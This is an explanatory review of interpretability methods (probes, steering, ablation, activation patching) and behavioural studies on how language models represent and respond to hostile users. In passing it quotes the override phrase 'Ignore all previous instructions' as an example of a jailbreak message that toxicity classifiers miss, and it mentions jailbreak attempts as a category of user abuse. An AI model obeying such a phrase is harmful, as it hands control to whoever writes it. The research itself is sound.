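# How language models represent a user's hostility, and whether this shapes their replies

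## What would show that a model represents a user's hostility and acts on it?

People are sometimes rude to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user whose code still doesn't run may swear at the model, call it stupid or threaten to delete it. The model may then apologise, continue in the same even tone, or reply with hostility.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model as well as the text it produces. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that several small models track whether a text is positive or negative along a single line in those numbers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Something inside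 a model with such patterns very likely changes when a user calls it an idiot, but that is true of any program that processes the words. It takes much more evidence to show that the model represents the user's hostility and that this representation helps determine the tone of the reply.

Hostility here means language with which a user attacks, insults, threatens or demeans the model. A user who is furious with a landlord is not hostile in this sense, nor is one who politely asks for help with a burglary. Automatic detectors often confuse such cases with hostility. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over 777,453 English conversations: a list of word patterns for abuse of the assistant, and the harassment and hate labels of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text for toxic content. The two agreed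 only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of 223 sampled messages that only the moderation labels had caught, 8.1% targeted the assistant, and most of the rest asked it to write something toxic. Hostility should be judged by the rule Zeng and colleagues used to check the word patterns, which counts a message only if the user speaks in their own voice and to the assistant. This rules out quotations, fiction and translation jobs.

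Escalation is a reply, or a series of replies, more hostile than the same model would give a neutral user with the same task. A model that is curt with everyone therefore isn't escalating.

### Reading and changing activations

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites what is there. Each computes an update and adds it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

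$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that layer's attention update. The running sum at each token is the residual stream. The numbers in it, and the other numbers the model computes along the way, are activations. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and picks the next token from those scores.

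In the prompts Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude, the last token before the reply is the colon after "Assistant". Researchers often examine this "Assistant colon" because anything that affects the first word of the reply has to reach that position by the last layer.

Most of the methods below assume that a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the model's activation vector moves further in that direction as the concept gets stronger. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds for some concepts but not others.

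A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. To build one for hostility, a researcher runs the model on hostile and neutral messages, saves the vector $h$ at one layer and one token, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the hostile messages and near 0 for the neutral ones ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). The usual grade is the AUC, the chance that a random hostile message scores higher than a random neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A high AUC on new messages shows that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract. It doesn't show that any later layer uses it.

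A probe that detects hostility accurately may not show much about the model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used no language model and represented each text by the average of fixed word vectors, ignoring word order. Directions built from these averages still sorted stories by emotion with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, although the writer of the stories was told never to name the emotion. So a hostility probe with an AUC of 0.88 could be detecting only the vocabulary of hostile messages. A probe has to beat this word-vector baseline for its accuracy to be informative about the model. It should also score much higher when fitted to the true labels than when fitted to random ones. Otherwise, the classifier's flexibility may explain the score.

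Difference-in-means is a cheaper way to get a direction, with no fitting at all:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{hostile}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{neutral})$$

A direction found by subtracting one set of texts from another depends on both sets. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an emotion vector is the average activation over stories about one emotion minus the average over the other emotions, after a clean-up step that removes the main axes of variation in neutral text. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) used the same clean-up to extract a "pain" direction from 25 open models, with control sentences that included fear and negative emotion. Barenholtz reports that, with these controls, the pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the negative-emotion direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). With neutral text as the control,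 the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Subtracting neutral messages from hostile ones would probably also produce a direction that largely represents general negativity.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers often give the strength $\alpha$ relative to the typical length of the residual-stream vector, so 0.5 means a push half that length. If the reply changes, this shows that a push along $v$ can change it, but not that the model moves along $v$ by itself when a user is rude. A hard enough push in almost any direction will change something, so researchers need to compare a steering result with pushes of the same length in random directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, go further and compare the effects of directions at the same side effect, measured by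 how far each push shifts the model's next-word predictions on unrelated neutral sentences.

Ablation takes something out. A researcher can replace a component's activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset, or delete only the part of the vector that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

If the model now replies to the hostile user as it would to a neutral one, either the deleted part contributed to the original reply or the deletion damaged something next to it. If the reply doesn't change, the deleted part may still have contributed, because models keep redundant copies of information and some have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail.

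Activation patching uses real activations from another run in place of an artificial push. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the general recipe. Applied to hostility it would go like this:

1. Pick two messages that differ in one respect, such as "You useless program, sort this list" and "You helpful program, sort this list".
2. Run the model on the friendly message and save the activations.
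3. Run it on the insulting message, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the start of the reply moves, for example the gap between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure".
5. Repeat for every layer and token of interest.

Copying activations from the friendly run into the insulting run tests whether the insulting run's own activations were necessary for the apologetic opening. Copying in the other direction tests whether those activations are sufficient to produce it. The two tests can give different results. If the model apologises only when it detects both an insult and a mistake of its own, removing either signal stops the apology, but inserting just one into a run that lacks both does not produce it. A narrower variant, directional patching, swaps only the part of the activations that lies along $v$. All these versions trace only the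 difference between the two chosen prompts, so if the prompts differ in more than hostility, the effect may come from something else.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The phrase "the model represents hostility and acts on it" contains three claims. The first is that hostility is decodable, meaning that a probe can tell hostile messages from well-matched neutral ones on new data. The second is that the model uses what the probe decodes, so deleting or swapping that part of the activations changes the reply. The third is that the representation controls escalation, so strengthening or weakening it should make replies escalate more or less on prompts the researcher didn't tune on, without changing the model's answer to a coding question.

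A simple example shows that a model can represent a user's hostility without acting on it. Suppose the residual stream at the colon after "Assistant" holds only two numbers, $(x, y)$. The user's message sets $x$, which is 2 if the message is hostile and −2 if it is neutral. The developer's standing instructions set $y$, which is 1 if they ask for a blunt style and −1 if they ask for a gentle one. Let $s$ be the log-odds that the reply is sharp, so that $s = 0$ means a 50% chance. In model A, $s = y$, so the user's hostility doesn't affect the chance of a sharp reply.

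The probe $w = (1, 0)$ with a threshold at zero classifies every message correctly. Difference-in-means gives the same direction, since the average hostile vector is $(2, 0)$ and the average neutral one is $(-2, 0)$. Steering by −4 along that direction moves a hostile message with blunt instructions from $(2, 1)$ to $(-2, 1)$. The probe then classifies the message as neutral, but the chance of a sharp reply is still 73%.

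Model B has the same activations but a different readout, $s = 0.5x + y$. The same push lowers $s$ from 2 to 0 for the same message, which cuts the chance of a sharp reply from 88% to 50%.

| Message and instructions | $(x, y)$ | Probe says | A: $s$ before → after steering | B: $s$ before → after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, blunt | (2, 1) | hostile | 1 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
| Hostile, gentle | (2, −1) | hostile | −1 → −1 | 0 → −2 |
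| Neutral, blunt | (−2, 1) | neutral | 1 → 1 | 0 → −2 |
| Neutral, gentle | (−2, −1) | neutral | −1 → −1 | −2 → −4 |

If the readout is $s = r \cdot h$, steering by adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes $s$ by $\alpha\, r \cdot v$. Fitting the probe doesn't involve $r$, so distinguishing model A from model B requires an intervention, however accurate the probe is.

Patching can still mislead if the two prompts differ in more than the user's hostility. In model A, patching the whole vector from "neutral, gentle" into "hostile, blunt" lowers the chance of a sharp reply from 73% to 27%, but the change in style instructions causes the entire drop. Patching from "neutral, blunt" instead keeps the style instructions the same and correctly shows that hostility has no effect.

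In the toy example, the probe and the difference-in-means point the same way. In real models they often don't, because a good probe gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within each class. When the classes are bell-shaped with the same spread, the ideal linear probe is $\Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. Suppose the classes differ by $(1, 1)$, with a variance of 0.01 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The probe direction is then $(100, 1)$, almost entirely along the first coordinate. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, a push of length 1 along the probe moves $s$ by 0.01, while the same push along the difference-in-means moves it by 0.71.

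Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the direction that best detects a concept also steers the model, using three open models. For truthfulness, that direction had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference-in-means direction. For sentiment, it had 99 to 111%, although a direction between the two steered better than either. Sentiment is closer to hostility than truthfulness is, which is mildly encouraging, but the result may not carry over.

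Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found something close to both toy models inside one real one, Google's small Gemma 2-2B. They asked it about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented from real entities with an AUC of 1.000. Yet steering along the difference-in-means direction, which separated them just as well, made the model refuse less and fabricate more. For output format, on the other hand, a single direction both detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code marks and, when added, removed the marks every time, while none of 100 random directions did. (That direction came straight from the model's output weights, which makes its success less surprising.)

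Information can also affect a model's output where probes can barely read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model that counts objects. Patching certain tokens in its middle layers changed the count, even though probes could read very little about the count from those tokens. So if a probe fails to detect hostility at some point in a language model, hostility may still have an effect there.

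### What a "hostility direction" might really be

A direction in the model's activations could represent something other than hostility even if it separates hostile from neutral messages and steering along it changes the tone of the reply. This is because hostile messages differ from neutral ones in several ways at once. The most likely alternatives are rude words, general negativity, the user's emotion, the tone the model plans for its reply, and a judgement that the request is harmful.

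The remedy is to test the direction on prompts where these do not all occur together. A plus in the table means that a direction representing that column's property should be high on that prompt. The planned tone column assumes that the model stays civil when insulted.

| Prompt | User hostility | Rude words | Negativity | User's anger | Harsh reply planned | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
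| "You useless idiot, fix this loop." | + | + | + | + | − | − |
| "I'd hoped for competence, but I see I have you. Fix this loop." | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| "My sister called me a useless idiot, haha! What's a fun comeback?" | − | + | − | − | − | − |
| "I'm such an idiot, I broke the loop again." | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| "My landlord kept my deposit and I'm furious. What can I do?" | − | − | + | + | − | − |
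| "Please roast my haircut, as brutally as you can!" | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| "Could you kindly explain how to get into my neighbour's flat while she's away?" | − | − | − | − | − | + |

Only a direction for user hostility should be high on the first two rows and low on all the others. Real activations will be graded and noisy rather than simply plus or minus, but they should still be higher on the first two rows than on the others.

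The most obvious mistake is to treat rude words as hostility. When Zeng and colleagues checked messages that their profanity patterns had flagged, only 11.5% were genuine abuse of the assistant. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) warns that, in emotion research too, a supposed emotion circuit may be detecting the word "devastated" and not the feeling. The polished insult in the second row helps separate hostility from rude words, as does keeping the wording nearly constant. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for emotion by changing only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller. For hostility, one could compare "I'm going to delete you tonight" with "I'm going to delete it tonight", where only the target changes.

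General negativity is harder to rule out, since Tigges and colleagues showed that even small models have a strong direction for it. Comparing "You're an idiot" with "I'm an idiot" is useful because both are negative and contain the same insult, and they differ only in whether it is aimed at the model or the user.

Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or agitated it is. Anger has low valence and high arousal, so a direction built on angry insults might respond to any agitated message, including a delighted one in capital letters. Tagliabue and colleagues used a set of intense positive experiences as a control for this reason, and a study of hostility needs one too. It also matters whose emotion the direction represents. A present-speaker vector represents the emotion of whoever is speaking at that point in the dialogue, and an other-speaker vector represents the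 other party's emotion at that point.

If the hostile examples are messages flagged by a moderation classifier, the direction found from them could represent harmful requests rather than hostility, since most flagged messages may be requests for toxic text, as the 8.1% figure suggests. Steering with that direction could well change the reply by making the model refuse, which is different from escalating.

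The model's own planned tone is the alternative explanation that most easily spoils a steering experiment. Activations at the Assistant colon reflect both the message the model has just processed and the reply it is about to write. If a direction from that position represents the harshness of the upcoming reply, adding it will produce harsh words, but the result isn't evidence of how the model handles a hostile user. A researcher can separate the user's hostility from the planned tone by testing insulting messages under a standing instruction to stay warm, and friendly messages that ask for a roast. A direction that represents the user's hostility should track the tone of the message across both conditions. One that tracks the tone of the reply may still be useful for controlling tone.

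## How do models reply to hostile users?

Most messages to chat assistants aren't hostile. Zeng and colleagues, whose two detectors of hostility overlapped little, estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of the 1,498,473 messages in their audit. The messages come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. Some people used a demonstration page for the model Vicuna, and others used Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. Visitors to such sites often provoke a model on purpose, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

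### How often users are hostile

The lexicon, a list of word patterns, covers eight categories: profanity, insults, threats, hate against groups, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), aggressive demands, false claims of authority and pressure for sexual content. It flagged 31,755 messages. OpenAI's moderation labels for harassment and hate flagged 16,484, and only 3,240 messages were flagged by both.

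The two detectors still gave the same verdict on 97.21% of messages, because neither flagged the great majority. Detectors that flagged the same numbers of messages at random would agree on 96.83%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{97.21 - 96.83}{100 - 96.83} \approx 0.12$$

The overlap is small because the detectors respond to different things. "Ignore all previous instructions" contains nothing toxic, so a toxicity classifier doesn't flag it, while the lexicon usually doesn't flag requests for toxic text. In a checked sample of messages that both detectors flagged, only 35.0% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest were erotica and role-play full of swearing.

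At least one detector fired on 4.96% of messages, if all eleven moderation labels count, including those for sexual content and self-harm. Zeng and colleagues call this a loose upper bound. For a closer estimate they kept only the harassment and hate labels and multiplied each group of flagged messages by its share of genuine cases. With the lexicon-only group first, then the messages that both detectors flagged, then the moderation-only group, the sum is roughly

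$$\frac{28{,}515 \times 0.395 + 3{,}240 \times 0.350 + 13{,}244 \times 0.081}{1{,}498{,}473} \approx 0.90\%$$

About half of the genuine lexicon cases were coercion or pressure for content, such as jailbreaks, so insults and threats are rarer still. The upper bound of 4.96% may be too low for mistreatment in the broad sense. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that share held for the whole dataset, the total would be well above the bound. All four were attempts to extract content or force a role-play, and none was an insult or a threat.

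Jailbreaks and demands are most common at the start of a conversation, making up 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second ones. Swearing, insults and threats become more common later. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, their rate rises from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Both figures come from the same conversations, so calm users leaving early can't explain the rise. Zeng and colleagues interpret it as frustration accumulating over a session, but much of it may just be swearing. Across the dataset, the profanity patterns matched 0.79% of messages, the insult patterns 0.086% and the threat patterns 0.023%, and few of the profanity matches were actual abuse.

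The audit also links hostility to apologies. Users' next messages matched the lexicon 3.16% of the time after a reply with an apology, and 1.66% of the time after other replies. With controls for refusals, reply length and position in the conversation, the odds of a hostile next message were 1.56 times as high after an apology. Also controlling for whether the user's previous message was hostile reduced this to 1.25, so a good part of the link comes from users who were hostile before the model apologised. The rest could be irritation with empty apologies, since 56.6% of the genuine apologies in a checked sample came with a refusal or no real answer. But apologies and hostility may also both be common when a task is hard, and Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim.

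The hostility of a model's users is a poor measure of how politely the model behaves. The share of conversations with harassment varied more than thirteenfold between models, but most of that variation was already present in the first message, before the model had replied. Base models and "uncensored" ones attracted people who wanted to provoke them. Models that apologised more received less hostility overall, probably because they were better trained.

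The findings above describe how users behave after a model replies. Researchers have to insult models in controlled experiments to learn how the models respond.

### What assistants do under repeated abuse

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested eight models on harmless tasks. Each conversation has five user messages. The first is a neutral request for help with code, a factual question, a plan or a piece of writing. The next four continue the same task but move through frustration, insult, personal abuse and sustained abuse. The researchers ran eight scripts three times each in English and Chinese, giving 48 conversations per model. They ran them in July 2026 without adding a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions).

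Three other language models labelled every reply, and the majority decided. The labels separate kinds of behaviour that people might loosely call refusing:

- Hard disengagement is a flat statement that the assistant won't continue, with no way to resume.
- Soft withdrawal is any other step back, such as pausing, or stopping until the user calms down.
- Continued availability is an explicit sign that the user can still get help.
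- Task-related work means that the reply contains substantive content, such as code, edits or an explanation.
- Boundary setting is a comment on the user's tone or on how the user treats the assistant.

A reply can receive most combinations of labels, but it can't be both a hard disengagement and a soft withdrawal. For example, "I can help, but I will not engage with insults" sets a boundary and leaves help available. The table shows how often each label was given to replies to the fifth message, the sustained abuse.

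| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Boundary | Available | Task-related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27.1% | 35.4% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.0% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 87.5% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 14.6% |
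| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 29.2% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 79.2% |

Gemini ended half of its conversations, typically with a line like "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and never commented on the user's tone. Claude Fable 5 never ended a conversation, almost always objected to the abuse, and always offered to carry on later, but it did some of the work in only 7 of 48 replies. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually objected and kept working. These differences are far too large for chance. When the researchers shuffled the model names within matched conversations 100,000 times, no shuffle produced rates of hard disengagement that differed as much.

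The figures for hard disengagement are the most reliable. Against human coders, the automatic labels for it reached an F1 of 0.84, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For soft withdrawal the F1 was only 0.64 to 0.68, so Claude Fable 5's 87.5% for soft withdrawal is less reliable than Gemini's 50% for hard disengagement. The judges also saw only the latest message and the reply to it, which can make it hard to tell whether the reply did any of the original task.

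No model ended a conversation in reply to any of the first three messages. Models did so in 4 of 384 replies to the fourth message and 62 of 384 replies to the fifth. They may have been responding to the accumulated abuse or to the last message being the nastiest, but we can't tell which because the scripts always get more hostile as they get longer. The researchers sent the fifth message even when a model had ended the conversation at the fourth, and the model ended it again in only one of those four cases. Language made little difference overall, with hard disengagement in 15.6% of the English conversations and 16.7% of the Chinese ones.

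A smaller comparison suggests that insults matter more than repeated complaints. Of 64 conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but didn't insult the model personally, one ended in hard disengagement, compared with 11 of 96 that used the escalating scripts on the same two tasks. The two sets of messages also differ in wording, variety and severity, so Guey and colleagues treat the contrast as descriptive rather than as a measured effect.

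Withdrawal isn't escalation, at least when the model withdraws civilly. The researchers didn't code for apology, empathy, humour or moral condemnation, so their rates can't show how often a model apologised or retaliated. The rates also don't reflect the models alone, because a company can add instructions or filters between a model and its online users, including its own rules on abusive users. Activations can only explain behaviour that the model itself produces.

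### Speaking for someone in a quarrel

Models do write insults and threats when they write dialogue for an angry person. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, took five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos and had ChatGPT 4.0 continue them. At each turn they gave it the argument so far and asked for the "most plausible response" by one speaker to another. Then they asked it to explain its choice.

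They scored every line, human or generated, with a formula:

$$\text{impoliteness} = 2 \times \text{insulting constructions} + \text{rude words} + \text{use of "you"} + \text{scaled length}$$

"Idiot" scores 3 before length is taken into account, because it is a rude word and also counts as an insulting construction on its own. Adding a swear word before it raises the score to 4, and adding "you" before both raises it to 5.

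ChatGPT's lines scored about half a point lower for impoliteness than the real people's on average, largely because it used fewer rude words. It implied an insult, mostly through sarcasm, in 27% of its lines, compared with 9% of the human ones. When one man asked another how he'd like his glasses splattered over his face, the real reply was an obscenity, while ChatGPT's was "Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" Sarcasm also seems to have calmed the disputes, since the line after it tended to be less impolite in both the human and the generated ones.

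The generated lines also got ruder as the arguments went on. Their score rose by 0.08 per turn (95% credible interval 0.01 to 0.14), or a little over one point in fifteen turns. One speaker ended up saying "I swear I'll key your fucking car". In a few places, ChatGPT's lines were ruder than what the people had really said. For example, it had a woman tell a man to get a grip, when she had really said "Excuse me" and politely asked him to move.

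Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the history of a conversation can override a model's training to be polite. Lancaster University's press release about the work, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems learn "to seek revenge".

The experiment in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* doesn't show that ChatGPT returns users' insults, because nobody insulted it. The researchers made a civil request, and the insults were in a transcript. Plausible replies should get ruder as a quarrel worsens, so a gracious one would often have been a bad prediction. Tantucci and Culpeper anticipate this objection, saying they asked ChatGPT only to respond to each turn, never to reproduce the human conversations. That answers the concern about copying, but a request for a furious driver's most plausible response is still a question about the driver. At some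 points ChatGPT asked for confirmation that the material was for academic work and wouldn't cause real harm, which suggests it wasn't responding as a party to the quarrel. Part of the rise in impoliteness scores may also come from length, since longer lines score higher.

Writing a character's reply to an insult differs from being insulted, and the difference matters when researchers look inside the model for a representation of hostility. When a user insults an assistant, the assistant is both the target of the insult and the author of the reply, and companies train it to stay polite. In the parking disputes, the target is a man in a car park, and the model writes his lines. The model might represent his anger and use it to choose his words without any change in the assistant's own manner. To compare the two cases directly, researchers could send the same insult twice, once to the assistant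 and once inside a transcript with a request for the next line. Neither Tantucci and Culpeper nor Guey and colleagues made that comparison.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) also tested role-play, this time on simulated social media, and found a similar effect. Models playing particular users wrote toxic replies when the prompt included toxic tweets by those users. The larger models often wrote replies more toxic than those tweets.

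### Rude prompts and the quality of answers

Far more experiments have tested whether rudeness changes how good an answer is. Their results conflict, and the effects are mostly small. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) asked ChatGPT-4o 50 questions in five tones, and accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite wording to 84.8% with very rude wording. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) used 570 questions and found almost no difference for the same model (88.70% polite, 89.04% rude). *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models, and neutral or very polite wording did better than very rude wording in 27 of 36 comparisons. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) opened each question with a sentence expressing an emotion such as anger, which usually made little difference to the accuracy of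 three open models.

None of this measures escalation, because a model can give the right answer in an insulting tone. Broader quality scores don't help much. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) rated 22,500 replies from five models on the average of eight measures, only one of which was toxicity. If a reply's toxicity rose from 0 to 0.4 out of 1, the average would fall by only 0.05. Llama 3's English replies scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, but the average alone can't show whether the replies' tone contributed to the difference. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) simulated 18,000 conversations about cooking and found that impolite users got wordy answers that delivered less information for the energy used, which is a drawback for those users but isn't hostility.

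### Patterns that need an explanation

Models often apologise to angry users, but hostility may not be the trigger. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a judge saw more frustration in a model's replies after rejection without any insult, and one of those replies was a long apology for "repeated failures". In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), distress in Google's Gemma models grew as users kept rejecting their answers but stayed flat when users only told them to go on. A model could therefore apologise because it represents its own mistake, not because the user is angry. A researcher could test this by comparing a model's replies to insults after correct answers with its replies to kind corrections of real mistakes.

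Apology and retaliation may also be related. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines losing composure with a hostile user as a single behaviour, in which the model either collapses into apology and self-blame or shows anger and contempt towards the user. If one internal state, such as agitation, causes both responses, reducing it should make both less likely. If they have separate causes, suppressing hostile replies might not reduce the excessive apologies and might even increase them.

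Models probably reply to hostile users in a level tone most often, although the evidence is thin. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* cites an experiment by Quan and Chen (2025) in which ChatGPT 4.0 was less engaged with impolite prompts than with polite ones, but not clearly impolite in return. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports that only 14 of 52 negatively worded prompts got a negative answer from GPT-4, though the percentages in the same passage imply about seven. GPT-4 also rated its own tone, and a negative prompt needn't be hostile to the assistant. Level replies are the hardest to interpret from the text alone. The model may not represent the hostility, may represent it without using it, or may use it to counteract a tendency to reply angrily. The text could be identical in all three cases, but ablating the representation of hostility would make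 the reply less civil only in the third.

In the repeated-abuse study, eight models received the same scripted messages, but their rates of hard disengagement ranged from 0% to 50%. Even GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from the same company, differed by 31 percentage points. Perhaps all eight represent the abuse about equally well but training has taught them to respond differently, as in the toy example where two models share the same activations but read them out differently. Or perhaps some represent it more strongly. No model ended a conversation before the fourth message, so either the representation grows over several messages or the response has a threshold that only severe abuse crosses.

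The clearest cases of mirroring, where the reply matches the hostility of the message before it, come from models playing other people. None of these experiments measured how often an assistant, speaking as itself, insults a hostile user back. That rate would need to be compared with the rate for a neutral user who asks for the same task.

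## What did patching experiments show about sentiment and inferred emotion?

The causal study of affect in language models began with a simpler property than hostility, namely whether a text is positive or negative.

In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a single "sentiment neuron" in an older type of network. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues looked for something similar in transformers, the type of network behind today's chat assistants, and tested whether the models used it. The three models they studied are now outdated. GPT-2 small dates from 2019, and Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-2.8b have only 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. None was trained to act as an assistant, so they simply continue a text. The experiments are still useful because Tigges and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations from which sentiment could be read, and also measured its effect on the output, for real reviews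 as well as templates.

### Finding and testing a sentiment direction

The researchers needed prompts whose sentiment they could flip by changing a couple of words, so they used a template that produces text such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They scored the model's response by the gap between its logits for positive next words, such as "great", and negative ones, such as "terrible".

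They then took the activations at the adjective and derived a sentiment direction in five ways. Two were difference-in-means and the weights of a linear probe. The other three work as follows:

- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without any labels, and the direction runs from one centre to the other.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which the activations vary most, also without labels.
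- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, every pair of these directions had a cosine between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction's cosine with any of them was about 0.02 or less. The probe and difference-in-means directions were almost identical (0.99), although those two methods can give different directions. K-means and PCA found the direction without labels, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had picked adjectives that differed in sentiment, so sentiment was likely to be the main way their activations varied.

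Negation is a good way to check whether a direction built from adjectives represents more than vocabulary. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" should start negative and become positive once the model has taken "Don't" into account. Over 27 such examples, the sentiment at the negated word flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on the method. A hostility direction should pass the same test with "You're not an idiot", which contains an insulting word but isn't an insult.

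To test causality, Tigges and colleagues used directional patching between prompts of opposite sentiment in Pythia-1.4b, first on movie templates with new adjectives and then on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labeled, one-sentence film reviews. They made 460 pairs of phrases, matched in token count, from the reviews that the model already classified correctly.

| Direction | Templates: shift | Templates: flipped | Real reviews: shift | Real reviews: flipped |
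|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A shift of 100% means the model's preference for positive words moved all the way to its level on the other prompt. "Flipped" is the share of cases in which the preference changed sign. Each figure comes from the layer where that direction worked best.

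The random direction had almost no effect, so the model does use something close to these directions. But on real reviews, the four directions that merely describe the activations flipped only 12 to 17% of the answers, and DAS flipped just over half. The researchers trained DAS on this kind of swap, which gives it an obvious advantage on the templates, but the reviews were new to it too. Trained directions can also work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which is one of several known patching illusions. As with the reviews, a direction built from templated insults might do very well on more templated insults but have only a weak effect on the abuse that people actually write.

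The directions generalized best to real reviews in the middle layers. If sentiment were only a property of individual words, we would expect the first or last layer to work best.

Tigges and colleagues doubt that the sentiment feature they found is a single universal one, and suspect that it splits into more specific features. Their experiments also can't show whether a model represents "I hated this film" differently from "I hate you".

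### Sentiment collects at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues traced the movie-review task in GPT-2 small to nine attention heads, parallel units that each have their own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. Some heads carried sentiment directly from the adjective and verb to the end of the prompt. More surprisingly, others first copied it to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and later heads picked it up from there. They call this summarization.

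Most of the effect came from a single direction. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of the answers, compared with 97% when patching along all directions.

A harder task showed the same thing at punctuation marks. In each story, one person hates parties and another loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with a phrase such as "Jack feels very", and the score compares the model's predictions for "excited" and "nervous". The model has to use the right person's attitude, so the story's overall mood doesn't help. In Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do this, important heads attended mainly to the comma after "hates parties" or "loves parties", and less to the words before it.

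Attention patterns only suggest where information comes from, so Tigges and colleagues patched the words and the commas separately. They froze the attention patterns first because later heads could otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas, which would have mixed the effects of the altered commas and the changed attention.

| What they replaced with the opposite attitude | Change in the logit gap |
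|---|---|
| The whole phrase, with its comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

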